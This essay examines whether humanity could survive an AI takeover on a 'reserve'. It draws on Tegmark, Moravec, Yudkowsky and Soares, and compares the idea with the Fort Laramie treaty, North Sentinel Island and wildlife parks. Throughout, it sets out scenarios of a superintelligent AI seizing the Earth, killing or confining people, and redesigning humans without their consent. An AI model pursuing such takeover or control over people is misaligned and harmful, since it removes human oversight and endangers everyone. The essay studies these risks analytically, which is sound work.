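In some versions of the reserve, humanity survives but has hardly any land. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" future, an all-powerful AI keeps a small breeding population of humans for roughly the reasons that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Zoos exist more for their visitors than for the pandas, so the humans would probably get food, safety and only enough activity to keep them interesting to the AI. Tegmark also summarises Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, which is closer to a human reserve run by other humans. In the novel, the rich house the unemployed in robot-run welfare blocks and put contraceptives in the water, so that most of the population dies out.

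An AI could also keep people as data. Moravec told Platt that the machines would take the Earth painlessly and then re-create human civilisation in simulation many times, because they would be interested in their own origins. He concluded that we are probably already living in one of those simulations.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bleaker version, in which an AI kills everyone but keeps records and later sells a copy of them to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. The digital humans could then debate whether everyone really died. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know of in which humanity goes on living after superintelligence, though they don't think it is a happy one.

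| Reserve | Source | Is it serious? | What would protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | An online satire | No | Nuclear weapons on dead man's switches |
| Human-only zones | Tegmark | Imagined, not recommended | Property rights that AIs respect |
| The Earth | Moravec | Yes | Laws built into robot companies |
| The Earth or Solar System | *Sanctuary for Humans* | Yes | A promise by people still in control |
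| Welfare blocks | The novel *Manna* | Fiction | The owners' wish not to see the poor |
| A small breeding population | Tegmark | Imagined, not recommended | The AI's curiosity |
| Simulated people | Platt, quoting Moravec | A prediction | The AI's interest in its past |

### What would a reserve need in order to work?

A reserve covering only part of the Earth would be hard to isolate, because fish, smoke and viruses would cross its border. The edge of the atmosphere would be a better border, which is a reason to prefer reserving the whole planet. Even then, somebody would have to deflect asteroids. People could keep rockets powerful enough to do it, but the AI might regard them as weapons. Without those rockets, people would depend on the AI to deflect asteroids for them.

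The reserve would need a separate limit on heat. An AI could release only about eight times as much heat as all human energy use does now before its machines warmed the planet by a tenth of a degree. An industry that started at today's human scale and doubled every year would reach that limit in three years. So an AI that kept the Earth comfortable would have to move nearly all of its growth into space soon after it took over, when launching things would still take a large effort. The reserve's limits would also have to cover kinds of pollution that don't exist yet.

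The reserve would need a rule about building AI inside it. Tegmark's human-only zones ban it, and in another of his futures a kindly AI dictator forbids rival superintelligences everywhere. If people enforced the ban themselves, the AI would have to trust every future generation to do so. If the AI enforced it, it would have to inspect laboratories and computers and decide what counted as a forbidden machine. A cautious AI might ban a great deal, including software that helped doctors find new medicines.

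In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "gatekeeper", people build a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere only as much as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. Even this minimal interference blocks technological progress forever.

People and the AI would also disagree about the rules, such as whether a resident could shoot down a surveillance drone or whether a new dam broke the agreement. Countries sometimes take such disputes to an arbitrator, but that works only if the stronger side will accept losing. People could ask for simple rules that anyone could check, such as a maximum temperature. They would then at least know when the AI had broken one, but they couldn't make it stop.

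Finally, the protection would have to survive changes in the AI. Moravec thought that long-lived machines might divide their minds into a detailed design that they changed often and a constitution of basic principles that they hardly ever changed. A rule protecting the Earth could go into the constitution. But he expected constitutions to evolve too, as machines with more successful ones spread. A rule that made a machine give up a whole planet would not help it compete. The rule would survive more easily if one AI had no competitors, or if all the competing AIs had agreed to keep it.

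### Reasons to keep people, and the replies

Estimates of how likely an AI is to want a reserve are largely guesswork. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight wish to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that this wish would fail to protect them from the AI's industry at about 20%. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that the wish exists and is enough. A reader who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because the AI might trade with aliens. He gave only 1% to the AI having learned to care about people in training. He argued that if developers were skilled enough to give an AI real concern for people, it probably would not have taken over.

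One hope is that AIs would conserve humans as humans conserve nature. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think the wish to conserve nature is a quirk of human minds that an AI would be unlikely to share. They also point out that even humans feel it selectively. People campaign for pandas while giant earwigs and gastric-brooding frogs die out with little notice, and many would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

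People might also want to change some of the animals they kept. The larvae of some flies and wasps eat their way out of living prey. With better technology, people might give the prey an anaesthetic, or redesign the wasps to lay their eggs in plants. An AI could want to change us too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it breeding humans who have no loneliness, or no music, because it found them as unpleasant as we find a botfly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts a person as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their consent, so it might count no survivors in a reserve full of contented, redesigned humans.

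This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to love humanity just as it is, but a weaker one to the hope that an AI might protect the Earth for some other reason. Most of the beetles in a national park are alive because people wanted to save the forest, though few people care about the beetles themselves. Humans could survive in the same way if an AI valued the planet, but such an AI could also come to see them as the biggest threat to it.

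An AI's curiosity about humans seems a poor reason to expect it to keep a reserve for them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would feel curiosity as people do, just as they doubt that it would have a sense of honour. If it did value interesting things, it could use our atoms to build something more interesting than us. They expect the outcome to be worse if the most fascinating thing it could imagine were something very like humans. Scientists breed millions of laboratory mice because mice are worth studying, but they keep them in conditions no mouse would choose.

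An AI's historical interest in humans might not keep us alive either, because an archive might satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could preserve our brains in amber, or record where all our atoms used to be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that our genes created us, yet we use birth control to thwart their "goals" without feeling ungrateful.

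Turchin's point that an AI cannot undo killing people is more promising. AIs might learn to be cautious about irreversible actions, especially ones that destroy something complicated. An AI this cautious would favour keeping people alive over keeping only an archive of them if it doubted that its records were complete. But it might worry most about the irreversible damage people do. It could decide to protect the rainforest from us and keep a few million humans somewhere they could do no harm.

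### Land that treaties reserved

In 1868 the United States signed a treaty at Fort Laramie with the Sioux and the Arapaho. It set aside the western half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. No later sale would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. Miners poured in, and the government tried and failed to buy the land. By then the buffalo were disappearing and many Sioux depended on government food. In 1876 Congress voted to stop the rations unless the Sioux gave up the hills. About 10% of the men signed, and in 1877 Congress took nearly 30,000 square kilometres anyway. It took about 36,000 more in 1889.

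The treaty had a clear border and a strict rule about sales, but both failed within nine years because a discovery made the land more valuable than anyone had expected. An AI would probably also find new uses for the Earth as it learned more. The Sioux lost much of their power to refuse once they depended on the United States for food, and people in most versions of a human reserve would depend on the AI in the same way.

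Native Americans lost much more land by legal means. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into private plots, and the government opened the leftover land to settlers. Many Native owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934, Native American land had shrunk from about 560,000 square kilometres to about 190,000. This closely resembles Tegmark's worry that AIs could respect property rights and still end up with the land.

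*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges on its website that Europeans mostly kept some of their deals with Native American tribes, and that some of those tribes are still there today. The Navajo, whom the US Army had marched off their land, went home under an 1868 treaty to a reservation of about 14,000 square kilometres, which has since grown to about 70,000. It helped that few settlers wanted desert land.

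Courts have enforced other promises very late. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million for the Black Hills, plus 5% annual interest since 1877, for a total of more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for purposes of criminal law, nearly two centuries after the treaties that promised it.

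Native Americans could win those cases because they learned the victor's law, became citizens and found allies among American voters. An AI might face no court that could rule against it and no voters who would be ashamed of how it treated humans. But it might also be better at protecting a reserve than the American government, which often could not control its own settlers or did not dare to try. A single AI that really meant to respect a border might have much less trouble keeping miners out.

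### An island that India leaves alone

North Sentinel Island, where the Sentinelese live, is about 60 square kilometres of forest. Nobody knows how many people live there, but most guesses fall between 50 and 200. A 1956 regulation makes the island a reserve, and India forbids boats to come within five nautical miles. Indian officials used to bring coconuts as gifts, and in 1991 some islanders took them by hand. The government ended those visits a few years later.

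India has kept to this policy even after the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary, John Chau, in 2018. After Chau's death, police arrested the people who had helped him get there and left the islanders alone. In 2025, police arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke on the beach.

This is probably the most encouraging example there is. India, a state of more than 1.4 billion people, protects a group that has no army, no treaty, no vote and nothing to trade. Because this takes up only about one part in 55,000 of India's land, a little goodwill has been enough to sustain it for 70 years.

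The Great Andamanese, the islanders' neighbours, numbered several thousand when the British built a prison colony on their land in 1858. By 1961 disease and violence had left 19. The British had wanted a harbour on their land, but not on the Sentinelese's island. On Great Nicobar, further south, the present Indian government plans to build a port, an airport and a town. In 2022 it approved clearing about 130 square kilometres of forest, some of it inside a tribal reserve where the Shompen, another isolated people, live. So the government that carefully guards the Sentinelese's reserve is ready to build on another when the site is good for shipping.

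North Sentinel also differs from a human reserve because its people can't threaten India. A human reserve would include people who know how to build a superintelligence. An AI could make humans as harmless as the Sentinelese only by taking away much of their technology, and eight billion people cannot live by hunting and fishing.

### How people run wildlife reserves

The United States created Yellowstone, the first national park, in 1872, and has protected its 9,000 square kilometres through more than 150 years of changing governments, longer than most constitutions have lasted. But it has also interfered with the animals. The government had killed off the park's wolves by 1926 because people then thought of them as vermin. In 1995 and 1996 it brought in 31 wolves from Canada because people had come to think the park needed them. Officials believed they were looking after the park both times.

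Managers also decide how many animals a reserve can hold. In South Africa's Kruger National Park, rangers shot more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 to keep the herds at about 7,000. A reserve for humans would raise the same problem, because a population of eight billion growing by 1% a year would reach almost 160 billion in three centuries. If people did not limit their own numbers, the AI would have to enlarge the reserve, restrict births or let people go hungry.

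A national law protected Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary, and UNESCO added it to the World Heritage list in 1994. Poachers then cut the herd from 450 to 65, and Oman reduced the sanctuary by 90% after finding oil there. In 2007 UNESCO removed the sanctuary from the list, the first time it had removed any site. UNESCO could do nothing more, though it could still embarrass Oman. Outsiders might not have even that much power over an AI.

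Wildlife reserves are the nearest thing to a human reserve in one respect, because the animals never agreed to anything and can't complain. People keep the reserves because they want to. But people tend to choose land that is high, dry or far from cities, where few farmers would want to live, and humans in a reserve would need good farmland and a mild climate. They would also understand what was happening to them, unlike an elephant, which does not know that a committee has limited the number of elephants.

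### What would life in a reserve be worth?

A decent reserve would be far better than extinction. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Over that time, a steady population of eight billion people living 80 years each would add up to 100 million billion lives, almost a million times as many as there have been so far. But the reserve's durability matters as much as its comfort. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and about 100 billion people would live in it. That would still be a great many lives, roughly as many as there have ever been.

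Life in a reserve could be pleasant too. Moravec thought people were well suited to idleness, since hunter-gatherers in a good climate only had to spend an occasional afternoon picking berries or fishing. He pointed to the rich Gulf states, where oil money and foreign workers gave citizens good health care and undemanding jobs, and most seemed content. But those citizens controlled the police and could send the workers home, whereas in a human reserve the machines that did the work would hold the power.

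A reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes two levels of success, one in which humanity survives and one in which it also keeps control of the future. A reserve would give people only survival. It is easy to underrate what they would lose, because most of it does not exist yet. They could never settle other stars. If minds could grow by using more computing power, human minds would have to stop growing when the reserve's share ran out, while AIs kept growing. Even if people lived very long lives, someone else would have set the limit.

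Many people would not mind, for the reasons *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* gives, and it would be a mistake to tell them they had nothing worth saving.

Losing control would matter more if something went wrong. A country can change bad laws, though it may take a generation or a revolution, but people in a reserve could not change the AI's rules even if everyone agreed that they were cruel or no longer made sense. A small mistake at the start, such as too little land or too broad a ban, could last as long as the reserve did, and later generations would inherit it without having agreed to anything.

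Moravec would not have wanted to stay on a reserve. His 1988 book *Mind Children*, which Tegmark quotes, dismisses a long life spent "staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines" as they explain their discoveries in baby talk. So Moravec's 1993 plan let people leave the Earth and become something else, which would make a reserve much less like a prison. But he warned that people who waited too long to leave might find the space outside full of stronger minds, and that many of the latecomers would be eaten.
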